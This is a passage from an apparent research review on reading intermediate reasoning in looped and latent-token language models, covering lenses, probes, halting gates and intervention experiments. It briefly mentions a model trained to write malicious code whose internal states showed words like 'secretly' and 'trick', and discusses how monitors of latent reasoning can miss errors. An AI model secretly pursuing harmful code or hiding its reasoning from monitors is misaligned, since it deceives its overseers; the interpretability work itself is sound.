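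The three studies' conclusions differ more than their data. Each got meaningful tokens by applying the coda after a complete pass. Cui and Ye and the BlueDot project followed possible answers, which the coda is trained to score, while Lu and colleagues also looked for a number that the model did not need to output. Lu and colleagues stopped after 16 passes, so they would have missed a change at pass 23. The task matters too, because on a four-choice question a model can change its highest-scoring answer without calculating an intermediate result. Huginn's current prediction is therefore readable after every pass, but none of the three studies saw an intermediate result appear before the answer and lead to it.

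### Abrupt answers and halting gates

Another approach is to look at when the answer appears. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) studied a 30-million-parameter looped model trained on 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities. Each question required following a chain of one to ten relations from one entity to another. After each pass, Lam-Muir used the logit lens to rank the correct answer.

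The median pass on which the answer first ranked top rose from 1 for a single relation to 4 for ten relations. Some token has to become the top choice on some pass, so a change in rank alone doesn't show that anything sudden happened. Lam-Muir therefore measured the scores. When the correct answer took the lead, the gap between the top two tokens typically changed by 5.8 to 8.0 points in a single pass. The correct answer's lead or deficit also changed far more on these passes than on passes where it came close to the top without reaching it, though only 71 of those were available for comparison.

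No intermediate entity reached the top of the ranking on any pass. The model may have combined the relations without representing those entities. But following ten relations in four passes means averaging more than two per pass, so some entities could have appeared and disappeared between readings. They could also be stored in a format that W_U doesn't convert into their names. Lam-Muir notes that another looped model, DiscoLoop, has readable intermediate entities on two-step questions, so the result may depend on training.

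Lam-Muir also withdrew an earlier claim that the state slows down when the answer appears. After the answer appeared, 96% of the state's remaining movement, measured by squared length, only stretched or shrank the state without changing its direction. The final normalisation removes changes in length, so this movement had almost no effect on the prediction. The experiments always ran a fixed number of passes and don't show whether the model uses the sudden change for anything, such as deciding when to stop.

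Ouro's exit gate, a type of halting gate, makes that decision. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) give reasons to doubt that the gate shows when the model has finished its computation. They trained small looped models to do arithmetic modulo 23 with up to six passes. In some models, a gate weighted the training losses from each pass, as in Ouro. In others, the loss weights were fixed, and after training the researchers added a simple rule to stop when the top token leads the second by a chosen margin.

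With fixed weights that favoured early passes, the simple rule reached 99% accuracy after an average of 1.55 passes. Comparable models with a linear gate needed 2.80 passes to reach 95% and never reached 98%. Freezing a gate-trained model and fitting a new gate to it didn't help, but new gates worked well on models trained with fixed weights. The main problem was therefore that joint training made the intermediate states less useful, not that the gate was too simple to read them.

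On Ouro, the released gate and the simple rules performed about equally well. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, a simple rule was more accurate in five, used fewer passes in seven, and did both in three, though the differences were often small. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six passes, its gate signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 passes after the top token had stopped changing, so the gate's timing is a poor guide to when an answer forms.

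A confident reading may also be inaccurate. Olszowiec and colleagues tested each pass on tokens in the prompt, where the correct next token is known. Base Ouro was most accurate after three or four passes and got worse with more. The versions tuned for reasoning usually did best after one or two passes, and by the last pass their confidence matched their accuracy less well than at the start.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can predict, before Ouro commits to an answer, whether that answer will be correct. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, the model's token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted this just as well. Adding the hidden states to these predictors improved the prediction by about 0.05, but the test did not establish whether the improvement was real.

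### The Jacobian lens

The logit and coda lenses favour tokens that the model is about to write. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find concepts that a model could put into words later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) defines one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

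z = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The derivative in the first line is a Jacobian. It measures how a small change in the state at position t affects the final state at position t′, where t′ is t or a later position. The E is an average of this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a state's general tendency to produce a word with its particular role in that prompt, and averaging keeps mainly the general tendency. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the second line would be the logit lens.

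With the lens, Gurnee and colleagues found meaningful words in the middle layers of ordinary transformers that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". In a model they had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". When they suppressed the directions the lens had identified, models still wrote fluently but did worse on complex internal reasoning, so these directions affect behaviour. The readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version of the lens only covers single-token concepts.

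*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to repeat this work on a much smaller model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* makes the more basic point that the lens finds variables in a model but does not show how the model computes them.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced an improved version called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions have very noisy Jacobians that spoil the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates an average Jacobian for each group, and combines these averages with learned weights that mostly remove the bad groups. It also uses a modified gradient calculation from an earlier variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, that calculation treats some quantities, such as the normalisation divisor, as constants without changing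 the model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens recovered intermediate variables more reliably than either earlier version. They reported no test on looped models.

### The Jacobian lens across passes

Wang and Reid tested the original J-lens on two looped models, Ouro-2.6B with four passes and Huginn with 16. They unrolled both models and had to use special recording code because the standard tools keep only the last pass, without warning.

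A lens that maps states directly to the final one worked badly on both models. On Ouro, it showed only punctuation for the first three passes. Wang and Reid therefore fitted additional lenses that map each state to the state at the end of its own pass or a nearby pass. They applied these to Ouro on the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the first pass, the lenses showed literal words such as "footwear" and "shoe". In the second, they showed "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, and it remained in the later passes. On 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared from the second pass, but the full answer settled only in the fourth.

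Lu and colleagues looked for evidence like the boot example in Huginn and did not find it. The example comes from a single prompt, though, and finding "Italy" in the second pass doesn't show that Ouro worked out the currency afterwards. A related question about the country's currency before 2002 gives some support. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira, and "Italy" appeared steadily more often in the readings over its four passes. Huginn answered the euro, and "Italy" almost never appeared in its readings.

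The two models also limit the lens in different ways. In Ouro, "Italy" was present in the middle layers of both the second and third passes, but the average Jacobian between them did not preserve it. Wang and Reid attribute this to next-token prediction, which Ouro learned to do after every pass. Each pass seems to convert its results into a format suited to that prediction, and the next pass then rebuilds its internal concepts nonlinearly, which a single average matrix can't capture. Depth alone doesn't explain the failure, because the J-lens works over a similar distance within an ordinary 64-layer model. The J++ lens may have the same problem, since it still uses one linear map per layer.

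Huginn has no such conversion between passes, but each lens works only for states within about two passes of its target. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, Wang and Reid could read "Tokyo" from the second or third pass almost to the end, as long as they kept switching to a lens with a nearby target. Weight tying reduces the work of building these lenses, because one pass's lens can serve for the others. Two lenses fitted separately for different passes had a cosine similarity of 0.9991.

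The spacing of the targets can create a false trend. When Wang and Reid used only four lenses on Huginn, concepts seemed to build up over the passes. With a target at the end of every pass, the concept count was roughly flat through the middle of the run. The apparent build-up came from differences in distance to the nearest target.

The Jacobian lens also misses information that isn't affecting the output. When Wang and Reid asked models to remember lists of words, the lens recovered an average of 0.7 to 2.4 words, and the smaller looped models scored higher than the ordinary 27-billion-parameter model. A different way of scoring the same states roughly doubled the counts, so they reflect the measurement method more than the models' memory.

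*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends the lens to Mamba, a family of models with a recurrent memory. This memory carries information from one token to the next, not between repeated passes on the same token, so the paper doesn't address the problem at Ouro's pass boundaries.

### Decoders that answer in sentences

A few words describe little of a vector with thousands of dimensions, so some methods use a language model to describe activations in sentences. Patchscopes (2024) inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt designed to make the model explain it. LatentQA (2024) trains a decoder to answer questions about activations. Activation oracles, a related method that Anthropic published in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations.

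None of the studies of Huginn and Ouro described above used a verbal decoder, so their results don't show how well one would work on a looped model. Using Patchscopes would require choosing a pass in the receiving run, as well as a layer and a position. A trained decoder would need examples from different passes. If the state contains traces of the question, a capable decoder could also solve the problem itself and output plausible steps of its own instead of steps decoded from the state.

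### What a readout can establish

At the end of a pass, the model's own output layers show what it would write if it stopped there. Researchers need further tests to claim that a state contains an intermediate result or that the model uses one. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows why, starting with a case where the information is certainly present.

Merin made ten versions of each word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between the ten states at the end of the prompt must come from that digit. Subtracting the average of the ten states removes what they share, and a probe trained on the remainder could usually identify the digit, even in new kinds of problem. An ordinary probe, which uses the state from one prompt at a time, did far worse. The table gives the percentage of digits each probe identified, with ranges covering different passes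 or layers. Guessing would give 10%.

| Model | Probe on ten matched versions | Ordinary probe | Best ordinary probe with more training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 92–97 | 15–23 | 36 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 72–92 | 14–17 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75–98 | 12–14 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58–99 | 13–27 | 52 |

The two Qwen models are ordinary transformers, so looping doesn't cause this problem. If an ordinary probe can miss a digit that the model has merely copied from the question, its failure to find a calculated number is weak evidence that the number is absent. Vocabulary lenses can also fail for other reasons. For example, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that in Coconut these lenses represent multi-token concepts poorly, so the share of reasoning steps they recover is a lower bound.

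A successful probe can also mislead. Every token that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. A probe that seems to find a + b may therefore be combining separate traces of a and b. Merin first compares the probe with one that receives only the input digits, then changes the operation, for instance from "gave her" to "took", and checks whether the signal changes from a + b to a − b.

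Merin applied these tests to Ouro-1.4B just before it wrote the last digit of the answer to problems of the form a + b − c. The probe recovered a + b better than the inputs alone would allow, and the signal followed the change of operation. But the signal made up less than 1% of the variation left after removing the effects of the inputs and the answer. Merin also could not rule out that the state combined the final answer with c, which also gives a + b. Replacing the a + b signal with one from another problem changed the written digit to that problem's digit in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. Merin leaves open whether Ouro uses the sum.

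*Inside the Loop* (2026) combines the two kinds of test in small looped models that follow a chain of links from a starting point. It trains a probe for every step of the chain after every layer, then copies in states from a run with the same links but a different starting point. If the model uses these states to reach its answer, copying them should change the answer predictably.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B shows that information can be readable at a token where the model is not using it. Merin asked the model for the capital of the country containing a named city, without naming the country. From layer 12 onwards, the country was readable at the last token of the prompt with 92 to 100% accuracy. Yet through layer 20, replacing the whole state at that token with one from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer. Making the same replacement at the city's token in earlier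 layers changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84% of cases.

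## Reasoning steps decoded from latent tokens, and whether the model uses them

Merin's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B showed that a state can contain information that has no effect on the answer. Coconut and CODI are convenient models for testing this because each uses only about six latent tokens, which researchers can read, remove or replace one at a time. The developers of both models also made specific claims about what the latent tokens do.

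### Search branches and a scratchpad

Hao and colleagues claimed that Coconut's latent tokens hold several branches of a search at once. Their evidence came from ProsQA, which lists rules such as "Every yimpus is a vumpus" and asks about a category several links away from a named individual. They let Coconut produce k latent tokens, switched it back to text, and calculated how likely it was to name each category k links from the start. Because a name can span several tokens, the probability of a category c is a product:

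P(c) = ∏ᵢ P(cᵢ | context, "Every", c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

where cᵢ is the i-th token of the name. After one latent token, the top category had most of the probability, but the second and third kept some. After two, more of it had gone to the top category. Hao and colleagues interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which follows all branches one link at a time and gradually drops those that don't lead to the target.

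Shen and colleagues applied the logit lens to CODI's latent tokens on arithmetic problems. The result of an intermediate step was often among the top five decoded tokens, and the numbers used in that step were often among the ten input tokens that the latent token attended to most. This suggests a different reading of CODI, in which the latent tokens act as a scratchpad where the model stores one result and then uses it in the next step.

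### Changing a stored value

In a short research sprint in late 2025, a group of interpretability researchers tested the scratchpad claim by changing the contents of the latent tokens. They used a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B and 20 problem templates that each take three steps. In one, a team starts with 3 members, 5 more join, and then each member recruits another 2. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent token and 16 at the fifth. 24 did not appear at any of them, which fits CODI's training, where the written solutions leave out the last step.

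The researchers then overwrote single latent tokens with averages from other problems. Accuracy did not change when those problems had the same intermediate values. When the values differed, overwriting the third or fifth latent token lowered accuracy noticeably, while overwriting any other had no effect. The third and fifth tokens therefore carry the values in a form that transfers between problems, and the model uses them.

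In a more specific version of the test, the researchers predicted the new answer. For example, replacing the fifth latent token in the team problem with an average that stands for 20 should make the model answer 8 + 20 = 28. Answers changed to the predicted number far more often than when the researchers inserted a random vector, but only in a minority of cases. The model still had access to the prompt, which supported the original answer.

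To remove that second source, the researchers averaged away the specific numbers in the prompt. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent tokens raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact prompts. Inserting latent tokens from other problems with the same intermediate values had the same effect, but latent tokens with different values did not improve accuracy. This is the best evidence that any latent-token model uses the intermediate results people decode from it. However, it comes from one small model on problems with a fixed structure, and the 35-point shortfall shows how much that model also depends on the numbers in the prompt.

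### How many latent tokens an answer needs

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the latent tokens were needed. They studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent tokens, on arithmetic word problems and two logic tasks, ProsQA and the simpler PrOntoQA. In an early-stopping test, they ended the model's latent reasoning after zero to five tokens and compared its answer with its answer after all six. They recorded the point after which more latent tokens no longer changed the answer. The table gives this point as an average percentage of the full reasoning, with the same measure for models that write out their steps.

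| Task | Base model | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-2 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| Arithmetic | Llama | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| PrOntoQA | GPT-2 | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| PrOntoQA | Llama | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| ProsQA | Llama | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic tasks, the latent models almost always had their final answer before the first latent token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each latent token with the average for its position, which removes anything specific to the question. Accuracy on the logic tasks changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, but arithmetic accuracy fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points.

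These results weaken the search claim on the task that inspired it. Hao and colleagues had not reported which category had the most probability after the first latent token, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that it was the model's final answer. The probabilities that seemed to show a search narrowing down are therefore what we would expect from a model that had settled on an answer while reading the question. The early-stopping test can't rule out that Coconut searches during that reading. On PrOntoQA it may not need to, because every problem can be solved by moving at each branch to the category with the most links leading onwards, which is also the one the prompt mentions most often.

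Coconut's high score on ProsQA then needs another explanation, most likely its training. Coconut is trained on written solutions before latent tokens replace them, while the usual baseline is trained to answer directly, without any written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe followed the sprint's method and trained single models to answer in three modes, directly, with latent tokens, or with written steps, so that all three shared the same weights and data. When they trained GPT-2 models separately, Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA and the direct-answer model scored 76.0%. In the combined model, the latent and direct modes both scored 94.2%.

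Much of the benefit disappeared in arithmetic as well. The table gives the accuracy of the combined models on word problems.

| Model | Direct answer | Latent tokens | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 |
| Coconut, Llama | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 |
| CODI, Llama | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 |

Only the GPT-2 version of CODI clearly gained from its latent tokens. The sprint had measured a gain of about five points for the Llama version with a similar method, so the result depends on details of training. A model trained only to answer after latent tokens comes to rely on them, but one also trained to answer directly can do about as well without them. The drop in accuracy when latent tokens are missing therefore measures how much the model relies on them, and it can overstate how much computation they add.

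### Searching for a known solution

Because the latent tokens did matter in ordinary arithmetic models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used arithmetic to test whether whole solutions could be read from them. Their backtracking search works through a correct solution from the last step to the first. It looks for each number among the top ten tokens that the logit lens gives at each position, and requires a step's inputs to appear before its result. It ignores operators such as + and ×, which the latent tokens rarely show.

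In one example problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. She spends 10 × 3 = 30 minutes on crosswords and 5 × 8 = 40 on sudokus, for a total of 30 + 40 = 70. The GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly. The logit lens gives seven readings, one at the marker that opens latent reasoning and one at each of the six latent tokens.

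| Reading | Numbers from the solution in the top three, with rank |
|---|---|
| Opening marker | 3 (second), 10 (third) |
| Latent token 1 | 30 (first) |
| Latent token 2 | None |
| Latent token 3 | 5 (second), 8 (third) |
| Latent token 4 | 40 (first) |
| Latent token 5 | 30 (second) |
| Latent token 6 | 70 (first) |

The search starts with 70 at the answer and looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions. 40 appears at latent token 4, with 5 and 8 one position earlier, and 30 appears at latent token 1, with 3 and 10 at the opening marker. The whole solution is present in a workable order, and the readings look much like the steps of a person who takes two numbers, multiplies them, and then does the same with the next two.

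For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the search found the dataset's own solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also letting the search take inputs from the question raised it to 93%. Under this last rule, the other three models reached 65 to 71%, but they reached only 8 to 17% when every input had to appear in the latent tokens. They usually stored results in the latent tokens and left the original numbers in the prompt. The often-quoted range of 65 to 93% therefore applies to correctly answered problems when other valid solutions are accepted and numbers from the question count as found.

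Under that rule, the search needs to find little in a short problem. It would need only 30 and 40 in Carmen's case, and a single intermediate result in a two-step problem. Longer problems are a harder test, and recovery fell steeply on them. Between two-step and five-step problems, it dropped from 99% to 38% for the GPT-2 version of Coconut and from 85% to 20% for the GPT-2 version of CODI. Some of these failures come from the search itself. In one problem, Coconut skipped an intermediate sum and added three numbers at once, which is valid arithmetic but wasn't on the list of accepted solutions.

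As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions turned up only 2 to 8% of the time, so the top ten tokens don't contain enough numbers to match arbitrary solutions. A stricter control would use wrong solutions built from the same question's numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80 for Carmen. If a latent token represented several plausible combinations of those numbers, the correct solution would turn up more often than solutions to other problems, but it might not turn up more often than these wrong ones.

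The search also found correct solutions in 24 to 36% of problems that the models got wrong. In one, Bailey has $100 after receiving $5 a week for 8 weeks, and the model must work out how much she started with. Coconut's latent tokens correctly showed 40, but the model then added it to 100 and answered 140. The right answer, 60, was its sixth choice. A monitor that looked for the correct steps would have found them all here but missed the mistake.

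### Proposing a solution and testing it

The backtracking search works only if the solution is known in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe designed a second method, forward chaining. At each latent token, it treats the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It then lists the additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that could produce that number from earlier results, numbers at the previous position and numbers in the question.

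Several calculations can give the same result, so the method tests them by changing the question. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. The Llama version of CODI showed 17 at one latent token. Both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10 give 17, but they give different results when the question changes.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Number observed |
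|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The simple subtraction explains all three results. The method continues through the other latent tokens, then works backwards from the answer, keeping only the steps that lead to it. Here, it recovers 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390.

On 460 suitable problems, this produced a verified solution for 67% of the correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut when every step had to pass all three tests. The figure rose to 84% when each step had to pass only two tests, and to 93% when it had to pass only one. The 67% figure is the most informative, because the wrong explanation of Ali's medals also passes one of the three tests. Incorrect answers had verified solutions much less often, by up to 62 percentage points, so a missing solution could be a sign that an answer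 is wrong.

These tests show more than a numerical match, because the decoded value has to follow changes in the question. But they don't show that the model later uses the value. Changing 22 to 23 alters every part of the computation that depends on that number, whether or not the latent token contributes to the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and present the recovered solutions as plausible hypotheses about how the model arrived at its answer.

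The method also requires that numbers be distinct single tokens, that the set of possible operations be small, and that each step depend on something in the prompt. It would not work on "What is the capital of the country shaped like a boot?", where the intermediate step comes from the model's own knowledge.

### The same patterns without recurrence

A pattern in latent tokens supports a claim about latent reasoning only if it is absent from models that don't reason that way. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four controls. The most important is a pause model, which has the same curriculum as Coconut and the same extra positions between question and answer, but fills them with learned tokens that don't depend on the question instead of feeding hidden states back as input. Another control keeps Coconut's recurrence but disrupts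 its curriculum by switching to a random other stage 30% of the time. The other two are an untrained GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained on written solutions, both with extra positions forced in.

On ProsQA, Coconut showed the pattern that Hao and colleagues had described, in which the correct branch became more probable and the distribution more concentrated as latent tokens accumulated. The pause model showed the same pattern without recurrence, while the Coconut model trained on the disturbed curriculum showed the reverse despite having recurrence. The pattern therefore seems to come from the curriculum rather than from feeding states back into the model. Aswal and colleagues add that nearly all the probability on candidate categories belonged to categories that led to the target. A model that held competing branches at once should also give substantial probability to some categories that don't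 lead to the target.

The scratchpad pattern was no more distinctive. Correct intermediate results appeared more often at the pause model's extra positions than at CODI's latent tokens, yet the pause model solved only 26.4% of the arithmetic problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. A GPT-2 model trained on written solutions, without ever using latent tokens, showed some of the same alternation between numbers and formatting. In every model, the match between the order of the latent tokens and the order of the steps broke down quickly as problems got longer. The regular alternation disappeared in the Llama version of CODI.

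Attention is an even weaker sign. Aswal and colleagues measured how much the position just before the answer attended to the extra positions. In the untrained GPT-2, a substantial share of that position's attention went to them, even though they could contain no learned reasoning.

This doesn't refute the sprint's result. A pause model can also calculate 8 at one extra position and read it from another through attention, since its layers do ordinary computation at every position. The control shows that decodable intermediate results don't require recurrence. Testing whether the model uses those results requires an intervention.

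### What happens when the latent tokens go

The simplest intervention is to remove all the latent tokens, which Aswal and colleagues did at test time for each GPT-2 model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Graph task, intact | Graph task, removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, disturbed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
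| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

In the Coconut and CODI results, as in the early-stopping test, latent tokens are dispensable on the graph task but important in arithmetic. However, the disturbed-curriculum model did better at arithmetic without latent tokens than with them, and better than the original Coconut did with or without them. This is possibly because its training kept returning to early stages, where the model writes out its steps, so it may go back to writing them when it has no latent tokens. The original Coconut had moved on from those stages, so some of its 28-point fall without latent tokens may come from having to answer in an unfamiliar format.

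Removal can also miss the influence of latent tokens if the model has a backup route to the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore used causal tracing, patching activations from one question (the clean run) into a run on a question with a different answer (the corrupted run). They measured how far each patch restored the clean predictions:

IE = 1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted

IE stands for indirect effect. KL measures how far a run's token probabilities are from those of the clean run, averaged over the answer. If the corrupted run has a KL of 2.0 and the patched run has a KL of 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.75. A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative value means the patch moved the probabilities further from the clean run's.

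On the graph task, copying in the prompt positions restored the answer, but copying in the latent tokens had no effect. In arithmetic, copying in a single latent token had a small effect, while copying in all of them gave the strongest recovery for both Coconut and CODI, even though the prompt still described a different problem. The calculation seems to be spread over several latent tokens, each holding only part of the information needed for the answer.

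The two kinds of test give conflicting results for the Llama models. Removing the latent tokens from the Llama version of Coconut cut its arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, but copying in all of them restored almost nothing. Only CODI showed strong recovery. A model may need some latent tokens to be present without using the specific numbers in them. The Llama-based pause model's extra tokens carry nothing specific to the question, yet its accuracy also fell without them, from 26.8% to 3.9%.

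### A few directions carry most of the influence

A latent token in GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, and most of them may not affect the answer. To find the ones that do, Aswal and colleagues computed the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to each latent token, which is the direction in which a small change to the token would affect the loss most. They stacked the gradients from many questions into a matrix and kept the fewest directions that accounted for 95% of its energy, a measure based on squared size. The table shows how many directions they kept on average for each latent token.

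| Model | All dimensions | Graph task | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 768 | 11.8 | 127.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 768 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Coconut, Llama | 2,048 | 2.0 | 302.5 |
| CODI, Llama | 2,048 | 2.0 | 167.7 |

They then changed only the part of each latent token h that lies in these directions:

h′ = h + (α − 1)BBᵀh

The columns of B are the chosen directions, and BBᵀh is the part of h that lies along them. Setting α to 0 deletes that part, setting it to 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it. In arithmetic, deleting it lowered accuracy in all the models, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. This is good evidence that the influence of latent tokens is concentrated in the chosen directions. Researchers could monitor or edit these tokens in 36 dimensions instead of 768, although the method doesn't show what any of the directions represent.

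On the graph task, deleting the part changed nothing, but amplifying it by a large factor changed some answers from Coconut and the pause model, more than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use latent tokens to varying degrees, and that even tokens that seem idle have some influence. The evidence for this is weaker, because they amplified by factors of up to 100, which creates vectors unlike any the model produces by itself. Sensitivity that appears only with such vectors is weak evidence about how the model normally works. In arithmetic, large amplifications along random directions changed about as many answers as those along the chosen directions.

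The idle latent tokens in the GPT-2 models also hardly changed from one to the next. On the graph task, copying the previous latent token predicted the next one as well as any map that Aswal and colleagues fitted, except in the model with the disturbed curriculum. A lack of change is much easier to measure than influence, but it does not reliably identify idle tokens. With Llama, Coconut's latent tokens were almost static in arithmetic, where removing them did the most harm.

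### Which latent tokens matter, and how they are linked

The sprint found that the model mainly used two of its six latent tokens. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for similar differences between tokens in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama-1B and Qwen3-4B. They set one latent token at a time to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how many answers changed. On arithmetic, 10 to 20% of answers or more changed in several models, often with a peak in the middle of the sequence. On commonsense questions, mostly fewer than 10% changed. Larger models changed fewer answers. Zero is an unnatural value for a latent token, but five other ways of overwriting it gave a similar pattern in the one model where Li and colleagues compared them.

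They also mapped how latent tokens affect one another. For each pair, they overwrote latent token t, stopped the model at a later latent token s, and measured how much the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens had shifted:

W(t, s) = average KL(original predictions at s ‖ predictions at s after changing t)

In models that write out their steps, most of the influence went from one step to the next. In latent models, much of it skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early latent token to the last. If this is right, listing the decoded values in order would misrepresent how they depend on each other. We should expect some skipping in Carmen's puzzles, because 30 has to reach the final sum without going through 5 × 8.

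The comparison with written reasoning is uneven. A written step contains many tokens, and Li and colleagues changed the state only at the last one, so later steps could still use the other tokens. A latent step is a single vector, so changing it changes everything at that position. Their graphs also show only the strongest link out of each step, which makes the structure look simpler than it does in the full table of influences.

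Li and colleagues revisited the idea of competing branches using yes-or-no questions on which repeated sampling gave both answers. At each latent token, they used the smaller of the two answer probabilities as a score, so 0.9 for yes and 0.1 for no gives 0.1. Scores from the model's own output were low throughout, which suggests that the model commits to one answer early. Scores from a separate probe stayed high until the last latent token. They conclude that the state still holds both answers after the output has started to favour one. But a probe that can't predict the answer also gives each option about 0.5, the highest possible score, so a high score could mean either that the state holds both answers or that the probe can't detect either.

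In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that the earliest latent tokens are "causal hubs" that control the rest. Removing latent tokens had a modest effect. Removing all of them changed 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Small edits to an early latent token had more effect, and one that followed the gradient towards the target answer changed 24.1% of answers. This shows that the token can steer the model, but not that it normally does, because the researchers chose the direction of the edit.

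They also moved whole sequences of latent tokens from one problem to another and report that this transferred a "reasoning plan". The transplants changed only 2.5% of answers, whereas transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. Their claim depends on a separate score for the direction of the change, which was 48.3% for latent tokens and 30.0% for written reasoning. This score is weak support for a transferable plan because so few answers changed.

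Chang and colleagues used larger models than most others here, with three to eight billion parameters. Their edits raised accuracy on every benchmark they tried, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The consistency of the gains suggests that these models' latent tokens have some effect on the answer, and the size of the gains suggests that the effect is small.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, found even less influence in Coconut versions of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They exchanged the latent tokens of different questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and accuracy barely changed. For Llama 3 8B, it went from 60.9 to 61.0%, while exchanging written reasoning cut it from 62.8 to 43.4%. Across the four models, exchanging latent tokens changed 8 to 23% of answers, and exchanging written reasoning changed 53 to 75%. Zhang and colleagues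 call the latent tokens placeholders. However, they had trained the models on PrOntoQA, where latent tokens are unnecessary, and tested them on questions that often depend more on recall than on several steps of reasoning. The result shows that latent tokens can have little influence in large models, but the experiment did not test models trained on a task that needs them.

### The case for matched controls

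Most of the disagreements above come from experiments that lack a comparison. Each common type of evidence for latent reasoning could also be explained in a more ordinary way, and a specific test can distinguish between the two explanations.

| Evidence | Ordinary explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Several search branches have some probability | The training curriculum | A pause model with the same curriculum |
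| Intermediate results are decodable | Training on written solutions | Models with the same training but no recurrence |
| Latent tokens beat direct answers | Extra training data | One model that can answer in either way |
| Accuracy falls without latent tokens | An unfamiliar format | Replacing stored values and predicting the new answer |

The claim that latent tokens carry out a search fails these tests for pretrained models that learn to use latent tokens on ProsQA. It may hold for much smaller models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite work on two-layer transformers trained from scratch, whose latent tokens resemble a mixture of all the reachable categories. Nobody has shown that deeper models learn such mixtures.

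In arithmetic, some latent tokens hold intermediate results, and in at least one CODI model, changing a stored result can change the answer to the one the arithmetic gives with the new value. This supports a narrow version of the scratchpad claim. The evidence does not fit the broader version, in which latent tokens list the steps in order and the model depends on each of them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* found that CODI stored every intermediate value in short chains but left out the middle ones in longer chains, and that it computed the last step at the answer position rather than in the latent tokens.

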